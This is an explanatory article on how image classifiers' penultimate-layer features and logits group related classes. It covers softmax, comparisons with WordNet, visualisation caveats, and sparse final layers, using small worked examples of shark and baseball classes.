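# Semantic structure of penultimate-layer representations in image classifiers

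## What is a penultimate-layer representation?

A penultimate-layer representation is the list of numbers an image classifier computes for an image just before it scores the possible labels. An image classifier is a neural network trained on labelled photographs to name what new ones show. Each training photograph usually has a single label, and the label "hammerhead" does not indicate that a hammerhead shark is more similar to a great white than to a baseball. Even so, photographs of related things tend to receive similar lists of numbers. Researchers study this pattern to learn how networks organise categories. Engineers hope to use it to flag images whose numbers break the pattern, because the network's answers for those images may be unreliable.

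### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early work, takes in crops of 227 by 227 pixels, or about 155,000 numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, the early layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, which produces maps of where an edge or a patch of colour occurs. Later layers combine those maps into responses to textures and parts of objects. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to raise the probability that the network gives to each training image's label.

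Near the end, the network turns the maps into a single list of numbers, the feature vector h. Many networks do this by global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average over the whole image. Each value then measures how strongly a pattern occurs, but no longer where. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, h has 2,048 entries. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) takes h from the average-pooling layer of ResNets and several other convolutional families, and describes it as containing high-level features that have not yet collapsed into class scores.

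One more layer produces those scores, and it is linear:

v = Wh + b

W is a table of weights with one row per class and one column per feature, b is a list of constants called biases, and v is the logit vector. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) calls wₖ, the row for class k, the template of that class. The logit of class k is vₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ, which is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight in the template, plus the bias. A feature counts towards the class if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative.

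The softmax function then turns the C logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(vₖ) / (exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(v_C))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability, so softmax never changes the predicted class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit, for example, has no effect because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

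### Two meanings of "penultimate layer"

Most current papers use "penultimate layer" for the layer that produces h. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extracts penultimate-layer representations from 162 networks because this layer is the final stage of representation before the output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier at the same place, into a penultimate-layer feature extractor and a classification layer that outputs logits.

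*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applies the term "penultimate" to v, because it counts softmax as a separate layer. In AlexNet, the eighth layer, FC8 (for "fully connected"), outputs one score per class and softmax follows it, so FC8 is second-to-last by this count. The paper calls FC8's output the activation vector. It also introduced OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that can reject an image as unknown, and is the source of the comparison between hammerheads and baseballs. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) calls h the "last-layer" features, because it treats the linear classifier as something that comes after the layers.

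From here on, "feature vector" means h and "logit vector" means v, even if a paper uses other names. A result about one may not hold for the other, as a small example shows.

### A hammerhead in four numbers

Suppose a classifier has three classes, no biases and only four features, which respond to a shark's body, open water, red stitching and a hammer-shaped head. A photograph of a hammerhead produces the feature vector h = (2, 1, 0, 1). The weights for the hammerhead class are (2, 1, 0, 3), so its logit is 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×0 + 3×1 = 8. The other two logits are calculated the same way.

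| Class | Template | Logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead | (2, 1, 0, 3) | 8 | 0.982 |
| Great white | (2, 1, 0, −1) | 4 | 0.018 |
| Baseball | (−1, −1, 3, 0) | −3 | 0.00002 |

The two shark templates have the same weights for body and water and differ only on the head, so the photograph raises the great white's logit along with the hammerhead's. The great white's logit ends up 7 points higher than the baseball's. This gap is hard to see after softmax, because one class has a probability near 1 and the other two have probabilities near 0.

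Softmax preserves the relation, since the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, but it pushes the relation into very small numbers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) makes the same point with a photograph of a BMW. A network will hardly ever mistake it for a garbage truck, but is still far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. The paper's remedy is to divide all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 4, the invented photograph gets probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, so the great white's probability is no longer tiny.

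Hinton and colleagues also found evidence that the scores of wrong classes carry usable information. A small network trained on handwritten digits made 146 errors on the test set, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of a larger network. When they withheld every image of a 3 from the small network's training, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected the bias for that class. It had learned about 3s only from the larger network's scores on images of other digits. They also warn that training puts almost no constraint on very negative logits, so those values may be largely noise.

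### What each vector can show

The logits are computed from the features by a fixed formula, so v cannot contain any information that h lacks, but h can contain information that v lacks. In the invented classifier, a picture with h = (1, 3, ⅓, 1) has half as much shark body, three times as much water and a trace of red stitching, yet it produces exactly the logits 8, 4 and −3. The directions in which h can change without affecting the logits form the null space of W. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

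*ViM* (2022) argues that this lost part is useful. A score that depends only on the angle between the feature vector and the null space separated photographs of textures from familiar images with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than methods that used logits. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%.) The argument applies only when there are more features than classes. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so with 1,000 classes its logits generally determine h completely.

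Even where the logits lose information, they keep more than one might expect of a list of class scores. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from their logits alone. The paper attributes the poor results of earlier attempts to weak reconstruction methods, though those results had usually been taken as evidence that the logits no longer held the details of individual images. It also finds that the amount of surviving detail depends on the architecture and on how the network was optimised.

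The logit vector is convenient for studying categories because its entries have names. The great white's logit refers to the same class in every network with the same label set. The entries of h have no such labels, and the "red stitching" feature above was named only for the sake of the example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that single units in the upper layers were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units, and concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. The seventeenth feature of one network also does not correspond to the seventeenth of another. Mahner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing networks through the similarities between pairs of images, which stay the same when the feature axes rotate.

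Neither vector reliably captures distinctions that the network didn't need for its training task. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' feature vectors overlapped heavily with the cats' because the task hadn't required telling the two apart. Closeness between two vectors therefore measures similarity with respect to the training classes, which may differ from similarity in general.

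### Distances, angles and averages

Two measures of closeness between vectors are common in the literature. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

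The measures can disagree. The hammerhead photograph lies at a Euclidean distance of exactly 2 from the hammerhead template and exactly 2 from the great white template, with the baseball template at 4.8. Its cosine similarities to the three are 0.87, 0.67 and −0.37. An identity that Müller and colleagues use explains the tie:

‖h − wₖ‖² = h·h − 2 h·wₖ + wₖ·wₖ

The first term is the same for every class. If the templates are also equally long, which Müller and colleagues take to be the usual case, and there are no biases, the class with the nearest template has the highest logit. Here the squared lengths are 14 for the hammerhead and 6 for the great white, so the logits are 8 and 4 even though both templates are at the same distance.

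Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling the photograph's feature vector to (4, 2, 0, 2) leaves every cosine unchanged, but it doubles the logits and raises the hammerhead's probability from 0.982 to 0.9997. Bendale and Boult didn't trust cosine similarity alone because two vectors can point in nearly the same direction and still be far apart. They combined it with Euclidean distance, although Euclidean distance alone performed about as well. Mahner and colleagues convert Euclidean distances d into similarities between 0 and 1 with the formula exp(−d²/2σ²), choosing a scale σ for each network.

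To compare whole classes, researchers use the class mean, which is the average feature vector of a class's training images. It is easy to confuse with the class template, which is a row of learned weights. Papyan and colleagues found that the two become proportional when training runs very long, as part of a process they named neural collapse. The mean activation vector (MAV) is the corresponding average for logits. Bendale and Boult compute it only from training images that the network classifies correctly, and separately for each of ten crops of the image. Because the final layer is linear, putting a class mean through it gives the average logit vector of the same images. For a single crop, the MAV differs from that average only because it excludes misclassified images.

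Most authors subtract the global mean (the average feature vector over all training images) before measuring angles between class means. Suppose three classes have means of (10, 4), (10, 3) and (10, 0). The cosine similarities between them all exceed 0.92 because the shared first coordinate is much larger than the differences in the second. With equally many images per class, the global mean is (10, 2.33), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1.67), (0, 0.67) and (0, −2.33). The first two classes then point the same way and the third points the opposite way. Real feature vectors need centring because they often have no negative entries, which keeps every raw cosine at or above zero. Papyan and colleagues regard the centred means as the more interesting ones and simply call them class means. The drawback of centring is that the angle between two shark classes depends on which other classes are in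 the dataset.

### ImageNet, CIFAR and WordNet

The labels in most of this work come from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It groups synonyms into sets, one for each concept, and arranges nouns from general to specific, for instance from animal to fish to shark to hammerhead. ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by these concepts. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the 1,000-class subset that researchers mostly use, which has 1,281,167 training images in total and 50 validation images per class. "ImageNet" below refers to that subset. The organisers chose classes so that none is an ancestor of another in WordNet, and included 120 breeds of dog, about one class in eight.

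Ordinary training uses only the 1,000 labels, not the WordNet tree above them, so the tree can serve as an independent check on whether the network's vectors group classes into the tree's superclasses, such as "dog" or "animal". The check is imperfect because some classes overlap in ways the ancestor rule doesn't catch. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), "laptop" and "notebook" cover the same machines, "sunglass" and "sunglasses" the same object, and elephants of both listed species can also be "tuskers". The paper estimates that 15 to 21% of validation images show objects from several classes, such as a computer keyboard and its space bar. Two logits may therefore rise together because both objects are in the picture or because two labels name one thing, and neither would be evidence that the network groups similar kinds.

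Smaller experiments use the CIFAR datasets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* documents both, each of which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, including cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred, which its makers sorted into 20 superclasses of five. Sharks are in the superclass "fish" with trout and rays, while whales are in "aquatic mammals" with otters and beavers. A network that placed sharks beside whales would be grouping them by appearance, and would score badly against these superclasses.

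### Real, fooling, adversarial and unfamiliar images

A real image, in this literature, is an ordinary photograph of one of the classes in the training data.

A fooling image is one that a network assigns to a class with high confidence but that people cannot recognise as that class. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) generated such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The one that the network classifies as a baseball shows red stitching on a white background.

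An adversarial image is a real image with a change that people hardly notice but that makes the network give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the change as a small distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original image x and the altered image x̃.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) image is unlike the training data. Here the term mostly means a real photograph of a class the network never learned, which Bendale and Boult call an open-set image. Li and colleagues call an OOD image near OOD when it resembles the known classes and far OOD when it does not. For the invented classifier above, a tiger shark would be near OOD and a heap of rocks would be far OOD. Softmax has no output for "none of these", and the AlexNet that Bendale and Boult tested labeled a photograph of rocks as a baseball.

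## Do related classes activate together for real images?

Related classes tend to activate together when the input is a real photograph. The first evidence was a single illustration of AlexNet's logit vectors. Later work measured the effect, first in convolutional networks and then in vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method used to compare the vectors.

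### The picture in the OpenMax paper

Bendale and Boult drew AlexNet's logits for each image as a strip of coloured pixels. The strip has 450 columns, one for each of the first 450 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and 10 rows, one for each crop of the image (the paper calls the crops "channels"). Each pixel's colour shows the logit, from dark blue and purple for very low values to bright yellow-green for high ones. Labels along the bottom mark the columns for sharks, whales, dogs, fish and other groups.

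The figure covers four classes: baseball, hammerhead, great white shark and scuba diver. Each class has four strips, which show the "model" (the MAV), a single real photograph, a fooling image and an unfamiliar image. Many of the fooling and unfamiliar strips look different from the first two. In the hammerhead's model and photograph strips, the columns for the great white and many other sharks, whales and large fish are bright, but those for dogs and baseballs are not. Bendale and Boult expect the same of a great white, with high scores for tiger sharks, hammerheads and whales and almost none for birds or baseballs. They name no related classes for the baseball or the scuba diver. They use the baseball mainly as a contrast to the sharks and count the scuba diver as distant from the hammerhead.

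They hypothesise that most classes have "a relatively consistent pattern of related activations", which the MAV summarises as a single point. They argue that this pattern should hold across viewpoints. A shark with open jaws looks very different from one seen from the side, but different kinds of shark look alike in each view, so both views should raise the scores of the same related classes.

The paper offers the figure as an illustration, and it can't support much more than that. The figure shows only one real photograph for each of four classes, and readers have to judge the pattern by eye. Measuring the pattern would require testing many classes and comparing the results with an independent standard of relatedness, and preferably also with chance.

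### Scores that rise and fall together

One way to cover all classes is to ask which outputs vary together over a large set of images. For classes j and k, the covariance is the average of

(vⱼ − v̄ⱼ)(vₖ − v̄ₖ)

over the images, where v̄ is a class's average score. It is positive if the two scores tend to be high on the same images. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 such pairs, too many to inspect one by one.

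Lu (2015), in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs*, used two standard methods to condense the outputs of a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Principal component analysis finds the weighted mixture of classes along which the outputs vary most, then looks for further mixtures, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. If all the shark scores rise together, a single component can give every shark a large weight of the same sign. Independent component analysis looks for mixtures that are as statistically independent of each other as possible. Visually similar classes ended up close together, and Lu could interpret the components as visual features that similar classes share. This interpretation requires a person to look at a component and decide what its classes have in common.

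### Agreement with WordNet

In *Extracting Visual Patterns from Deep Learning Representations*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2015) used WordNet instead of a human judge to determine how related classes are. They ran 20,000 ImageNet validation images through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer convolutional network, and averaged the activations over each class's 11 to 32 images. For each class, they ranked the other classes by the cosine similarity of these averages and again by closeness in WordNet. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

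The average ρ over the 1,000 classes was between 0.44 and 0.49, depending on which of nine versions of WordNet closeness was used. The paper calls this a strong correlation, though "moderate" might be fairer, since a ρ of 0.49 means one ranking accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Perfect agreement was unlikely because WordNet doesn't record colours or proportions.

They also drew the classes on a flat map designed to preserve all pairwise similarities. The dog classes gathered in one area, despite the visual differences between a Chihuahua and a Great Dane. All the wheeled vehicles except the snowmobile fell in the same quarter of the map. The widest gap separated living things from everything else, though a few classes landed on the wrong side of it. Snorkels and dog sleds sat among the living things, probably because photographs of them so often include people or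 dogs. The coral reef did too, although WordNet doesn't classify it as an organism.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues obtained these results by joining the outputs of 27 layers from across the network into vectors of more than a million entries, rather than by using the feature vector alone. When they used only the top 22% of the network, the correlation with WordNet was significantly lower, though still present. The middle 55% did almost as well as all the layers together. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a semantic order in GoogLeNet as a whole than in the layer just before the class scores. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* (Huang, Zhen and Liu, 2021) likewise found that AlexNet's representations of object categories form a hierarchy.

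### Length, direction and the shared part

Raw Euclidean distance can hide this order because it depends on how strongly features are active as well as which ones are active. The invented classifier has four features: body, water, stitching and hammer-shaped head. A vivid hammerhead photograph might give (4, 2, 0, 2), a faint one (1, ½, 0, ½) and a faint baseball (0, 0, 1, 0). The faint hammerhead is 3.67 away from the vivid one but only 1.58 from the baseball. However, its cosine similarity is 1 with the vivid hammerhead and 0 with the baseball.

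If every vector has length 1, the problem disappears, since

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

and the two measures then rank all pairs identically. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tried both, and the choice made little difference to the agreement with WordNet. Their best results came from normalised class vectors, for which one would expect the two to agree closely.

High dimensionality can also make nearly all pairs of feature vectors look equally far apart. If each of a vector's 2,048 entries were an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, the distance between two such vectors would average about 64, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Their cosine would usually be within a few hundredths of zero. Real features are correlated, so they behave as if they had fewer dimensions, which weakens the effect. Even so, a distance or cosine means little unless one knows its usual range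 for unrelated pairs.

That range need not be centred on zero. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped the vectors of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Their average cosine similarity was 0.298, which fell to −0.001 when the mean was subtracted from the vectors. In that network, a cosine of 0.3 between sharks and whales before mean subtraction would not be evidence that they are related, because two arbitrary clusters would score about the same.

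In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) also centre the class means of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, before computing cosines. They subtract the average over all 1,000 ImageNet classes even when they study only 200, so the reference point doesn't depend on which classes they select.

Centring makes the class means add up to zero, so if the centred means are equally long, the average cosine between them is exactly −1/(C − 1) for C classes. This is about −0.001 with 1,000 classes, which hardly matters, but −0.5 with three. A strongly negative cosine in a dataset with very few classes may therefore come from centring alone.

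### Maps of many models

The largest collection of penultimate-layer vectors is SEMASIA (Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026). For images from eight datasets, the researchers recorded the vector just before the final task-specific part of 1,697 pretrained vision models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They report consistent clusters and hierarchical neighbourhoods across models and datasets.

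Most of the detailed evidence for the clusters comes from only one vision transformer, AIMv2, which has 2,048-dimensional vectors. In a two-dimensional map of images from seven datasets, flowers from the Oxford Flowers dataset shared a region with flowers from CIFAR-100. Large mammals from different datasets also grouped together, as did vehicles. In a second projection, with six axes, one axis separated cats from dogs and bears, another separated dogs from bears, and another separated whales and their relatives from furred mammals.

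Pandolfo and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, animals and vehicles formed two broad groups, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, footwear separated from garments. When they trained the same kind of encoder to reconstruct its input instead of classifying it, the groups were much weaker, so the architecture alone doesn't account for the clusters.

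Nearly all these clusters appear in maps made with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods place points in two or a few dimensions so that close neighbours in the original space stay close, but they do not preserve longer distances well. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE map with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data, and that data with arbitrarily weak separation could have produced exactly the same map. In one of its examples, t-SNE shows two distinct clusters although all the input points are almost equally far apart. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly treat them as real distances, despite long-standing advice against it.

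A map that places sharks beside whales is therefore a reason to measure their distance in the full space. The map doesn't show how far either group is from the dogs. In SEMASIA, Pandolfo and colleagues made a comparison that relies less on maps. They clustered the CIFAR-10 vectors of two vision transformers separately, then paired the clusters by how many images they shared. Four of the five pairs matched in content. The fifth paired a cluster of mostly aircraft and watercraft with one of small animals, because the vehicles were spread over several clusters in the second model.

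### Vision transformers against a shuffled tree

Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested vision transformers in the full space and compared the result with chance. They gave each concept in the WordNet tree, such as "dog" or "mammal", the average vector of its ImageNet images. In a perfectly ordered space, every concept u would be more similar to each of its descendants v than to any concept w on another branch:

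cos(h_u, h_v) > cos(h_u, h_w)

"Dog", for instance, should be closer to every breed of dog than to any cat. For each concept, they calculated the percentage of concepts on other branches that were at least as similar to it as its least similar descendant. They adjusted this threshold slightly so that outliers wouldn't determine it. Then they repeated the calculation with a shuffled hierarchy.

| Vectors | Violations, WordNet tree | Violations, shuffled tree |
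|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained vision transformer | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained vision transformer (CLIP) | 3.0% | 32.9% |

Random vectors score as badly as 76% because outsiders are compared with the least similar of several descendants. If a concept has three descendants and all similarities are random, an outsider has a higher similarity than the least similar descendant three times out of four.

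The raw pixels already produce far fewer violations with the real tree than with the shuffled one, so part of the order is present in the photographs themselves. Passing the images through an untrained transformer leaves the violation rate almost unchanged. Training removes about nine tenths of the remaining violations, reducing the rate from 27.9% to 3.0%. This drop somewhat overstates the gain in semantic order, because training also reduces violations with the shuffled tree. But the shuffled tree produces eleven times as many violations as the real one after training, compared with twice as many before.

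Unlike an ordinary classifier, however, CLIP learns to match images with captions, which may contain words such as "dog" and "animal" that ImageNet's labels leave out. The evidence from vision transformers trained on class labels concerns the class templates, not the vectors of photographs. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, trained six networks on Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. The cosine similarities between templates came to align with WordNet in both the convolutional networks and the transformers. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found similar neighbourhoods of classes in ten ImageNet classifiers, five of them vision transformers.

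The grouping also extends to the connections inside the network. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) extracted circuits for individual classes from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Each circuit is a subset of the network's internal connections that accounts for its response to one class. The paper measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that occur in either. The circuits for two corgi breeds overlapped far more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, which was most similar to those for rifles and assault rifles. Repeated extractions for the same class shared a core of connections but differed in the rest, so the exact overlap between two classes is somewhat uncertain.

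### Images whose losses move together

All the measures of vectors above depend on a choice of layer and of distance. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, avoid both by comparing losses. The loss of an image is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. They took Inception-v1, the architecture also known as GoogLeNet, and altered its weights slightly in thousands of random ways that kept the overall loss low. For each altered network they recorded the losses on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The similarity of two images z and z′ is the correlation of their losses over all the altered weights w:

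R(z, z′) = Corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

If recognising two images depends on the same weights, a change to the weights that makes the model worse at one should usually make it worse at the other. Adam and colleagues first tried the method on a small transformer that had learned two tasks, addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between losses from different tasks were close to zero, while those within a task were much larger.

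For ImageNet, Adam and colleagues took each image's 30 closest neighbours and measured how often the image's label and a neighbour's label shared an ancestor at a given depth of the WordNet tree. They divided this rate by the rate for random pairs, which also share ancestors, especially broad ones, and called the ratio "lift". For example, if half of the neighbours shared an ancestor that only a tenth of random pairs share, the lift would be 5. Lift was above 1, so neighbours were related more often than random pairs. It peaked at intermediate depths, since almost everything shares the broadest categories and the narrowest contain few classes. The researchers computed lift from the correlations themselves, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of the UMAP maps they also present.

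The analysis had to exclude pairs of images with the same label because random changes to the final layer's weights raise or lower the losses of all images in a class together, whatever the images look like. In an untrained network, ten steps of such changes were enough to recover every image's label. A similarity measure that includes the final layer can therefore group images by class even when the network has learned nothing.

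How semantic the network appears also depends on how far the altered weights may differ from the trained ones. When Adam and colleagues allowed large differences, an image's neighbours tended to share its colours. Keeping the weights closer reduced the influence of colour and sharply increased agreement with WordNet. Some of the closest matches also reflected relations that WordNet doesn't contain. For example, the neighbours of a fluffy fur coat included fluffy animals.

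## Why do related classes share activation patterns?

Related classes share activation patterns because the final layer computes their scores from the same features. A photograph that activates a feature for shark bodies raises the score of every class with a positive weight on that feature. This arithmetic doesn't explain why training gives related classes similar weights. Experiments suggest that the shared features respond to the parts, colours and textures of objects, and to the scenery around them.

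### Class scores as sums of common features

Over a set of images, the logit of class i is vᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Subtracting its average removes the bias, which is the same for every image:

vᵢ − v̄ᵢ = wᵢ·(h − h̄)

Multiplying this by the same expression for class j and averaging over the images gives the covariance of the two scores:

Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) = wᵢᵀ S wⱼ

S is the covariance matrix of the features. Each pair of features contributes its covariance, multiplied by class i's weight on one feature and class j's weight on the other.

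If all features vary equally and independently, the correlation between two classes' scores equals the cosine similarity of their templates. In the invented classifier, the hammerhead template, (2, 1, 0, 3), has a cosine similarity of 0.22 with the great white template, (2, 1, 0, −1), and −0.24 with the baseball template, (−1, −1, 3, 0). Over many images, the two shark scores would therefore tend to rise together, while the baseball score would tend to fall as the hammerhead score rose.

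The correlation between the two sharks is only 0.22 because their templates differ on the hammer-shaped head, and this calculation lets the head feature vary as much as the others. Such heads would be rare among 1,000 classes, so the feature would vary less. If it had a tenth of the variance of the other features, the correlation would be 0.86.

Real features don't vary independently, so two class scores can rise together even if their templates share no features. Suppose one class has a positive weight only on shark bodies and another only on water. Their templates are at right angles, but their scores covary with the same sign as bodies and water do, which is positive if sharks usually appear in water. The cosine between templates leaves out this effect. The effect also depends on the images, because a different set of photographs has a different feature covariance matrix S.

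Some networks have too few features to avoid sharing them between classes. ResNet-18 has 512 features, so its 1,000 ImageNet logits can't all vary independently. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and could in principle reserve two for each class, so the explanation for sharing there has to come from training.

### Why training keeps rivals close

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y for an image of class y. Its derivative with respect to a logit is

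∂ℓ/∂vₖ = pₖ for a wrong class k, and p_y − 1 for the correct class.

Each training step moves the templates against this derivative, adding (1 − p_y)h to the correct class's template and subtracting pₖh from each wrong class's template, both scaled by the step size.

Similar images produce similar templates from the first step. Suppose that all weights start at zero, so that each of the three classes has a probability of 1/3, and that there is one training photograph per class. Their feature vectors are (2, 1, 0, 1) for the hammerhead, (2, 1, 0, 0) for the great white and (0, 0, 1, 0) for the baseball. With a step size of 1, the changes add up to these templates:

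| Class | Body | Water | Stitching | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammerhead | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Great white | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Baseball | −1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The two shark classes share all their weights except those in the head. If every class has the same number of images and the head's weights start at zero, the first training step makes each class's template in the head proportional to the class mean minus the global mean. Classes with similar photographs therefore start out with similar templates, even though their labels contain no information about similarity. In a real network, this proportionality is only approximate because the features change at the same time and the weights start at small random values.

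The same derivative explains why the sharks stay close later in training. For the hammerhead photograph from the first example, the step pushes the great white's logit down about 1,100 times as hard as the baseball's. But the push on the great white drops from 0.018 to about 0.0003 as the hammerhead's lead over it grows from 4 points to 8. The great white's score may still be far above the baseball's at that point, and the loss does almost nothing to lower it further.

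Training also changes the features, mainly those that distinguish competing classes. For this photograph, the loss pushes h in the direction of the hammerhead template minus the probability-weighted average of all three templates. That difference is almost exactly (0, 0, 0, 0.07), so the head feature grows while the body and water features, which both sharks use, barely change.

The probability of a wrong class never reaches zero, so the pressure to lower it never stops completely. The argument explains why related classes stay close for a time, but not what happens if training continues long after the network classifies every training image correctly.

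### Parts, colours and textures

The final layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for every class, too many for a person to inspect. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) keeps the features but fits a new final layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. About 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy, which fell from 74.0% to 72.2% in one comparison.

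To find out what classes have in common, researchers selected 1,000 pairs in which both classes had a substantial weight on the same feature. Annotators saw the three images from each class that activated the feature most. They judged whether all six images shared a pattern, described any pattern they found, and marked it as part of the object or of its surroundings. Their descriptions mostly concerned colour and shape. One pair was marimba and ice lolly, so classes can share a feature without being related in any taxonomy.

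The number of features two classes shared correlated with how often the network confused them. The network often mixed up piers and suspension bridges, for example, with error rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other.

However, the sparse layer gives a simplified picture of the original network. Without the ten largest weights for each class, the original layer still classified 55% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 11% for the sparse layer. An ordinary classifier evidently bases its predictions on many more features than anyone has labelled.

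*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the final layer further. It selects 50 features from a trained network, assigns exactly five to each class with a weight of one, and then fine-tunes the features. For 200 bird species, each feature is assigned to 20 species on average, and accuracy is 85.1%, compared with 86.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The dot product of two templates is then the number of features they share. The Rottweiler and the Doberman share four and differ in one that responds to the head, so their cosine is 0.8. When a photograph of a Doberman didn't show the head, the network classified it as a Rottweiler.

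With 50 features for 200 species, some sharing is inevitable, but which species share features is informative. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of species that people had described most similarly using a list of 312 attributes. For these pairs, the templates were 47.9% as similar as the descriptions, compared with 34.0% in the ordinary network.

A shared feature can nevertheless respond to two unrelated patterns. In *MonoQPM* (2026), Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues trained such networks on a mixture of birds and cars, and some features responded to both. For each of these features, the researchers grouped images by which of the network's units were active. The groups separated the birds from the cars perfectly, so the feature responded to one pattern in birds and another in cars. They found similar mixtures in networks trained on ImageNet. The covariance formula still applies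 in such cases because a mixed feature raises both scores, but this isn't evidence that the classes look alike.

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate such mixtures. These small networks learn to rebuild a vector from a few active units out of a large set, ideally with each unit standing for one pattern. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 12,288 units on each layer of DINOv2. For every unit, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet group containing all of them. Ninety units in layer 36 of 40 each responded to every ImageNet class in a group of several, such as sharks and rays, whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

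Since DINOv2 was trained without class labels, such common features can arise from images alone. But the 90 units are less than 1% of the total, and complete coverage is easiest for groups of only two or three classes. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the method to an aircraft classifier trained with labels. Several units matched visible aircraft structures, though others mixed unrelated patterns.

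### What happens when a feature changes

The evidence from annotators is correlational, because it shows only which patterns tend to be present when a feature is active. Changing a feature tests its effect on the answer. For images that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a sparse final layer got wrong, Wong and colleagues identified the feature that most favoured the predicted class over the correct one:

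(w_predicted,a − w_correct,a) × hₐ

Here a is the feature. Setting this one number to zero corrected 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images. (Adversarial training means training on images altered to cause mistakes. It tends to make features easier for people to interpret.)

They then showed annotators some of these images and a picture of the pattern the feature responds to, without naming either class. The annotators found the pattern in 71% of the images, but a randomly chosen pattern in only 17%. So in most cases, the feature was responding to something people could see in the photograph.

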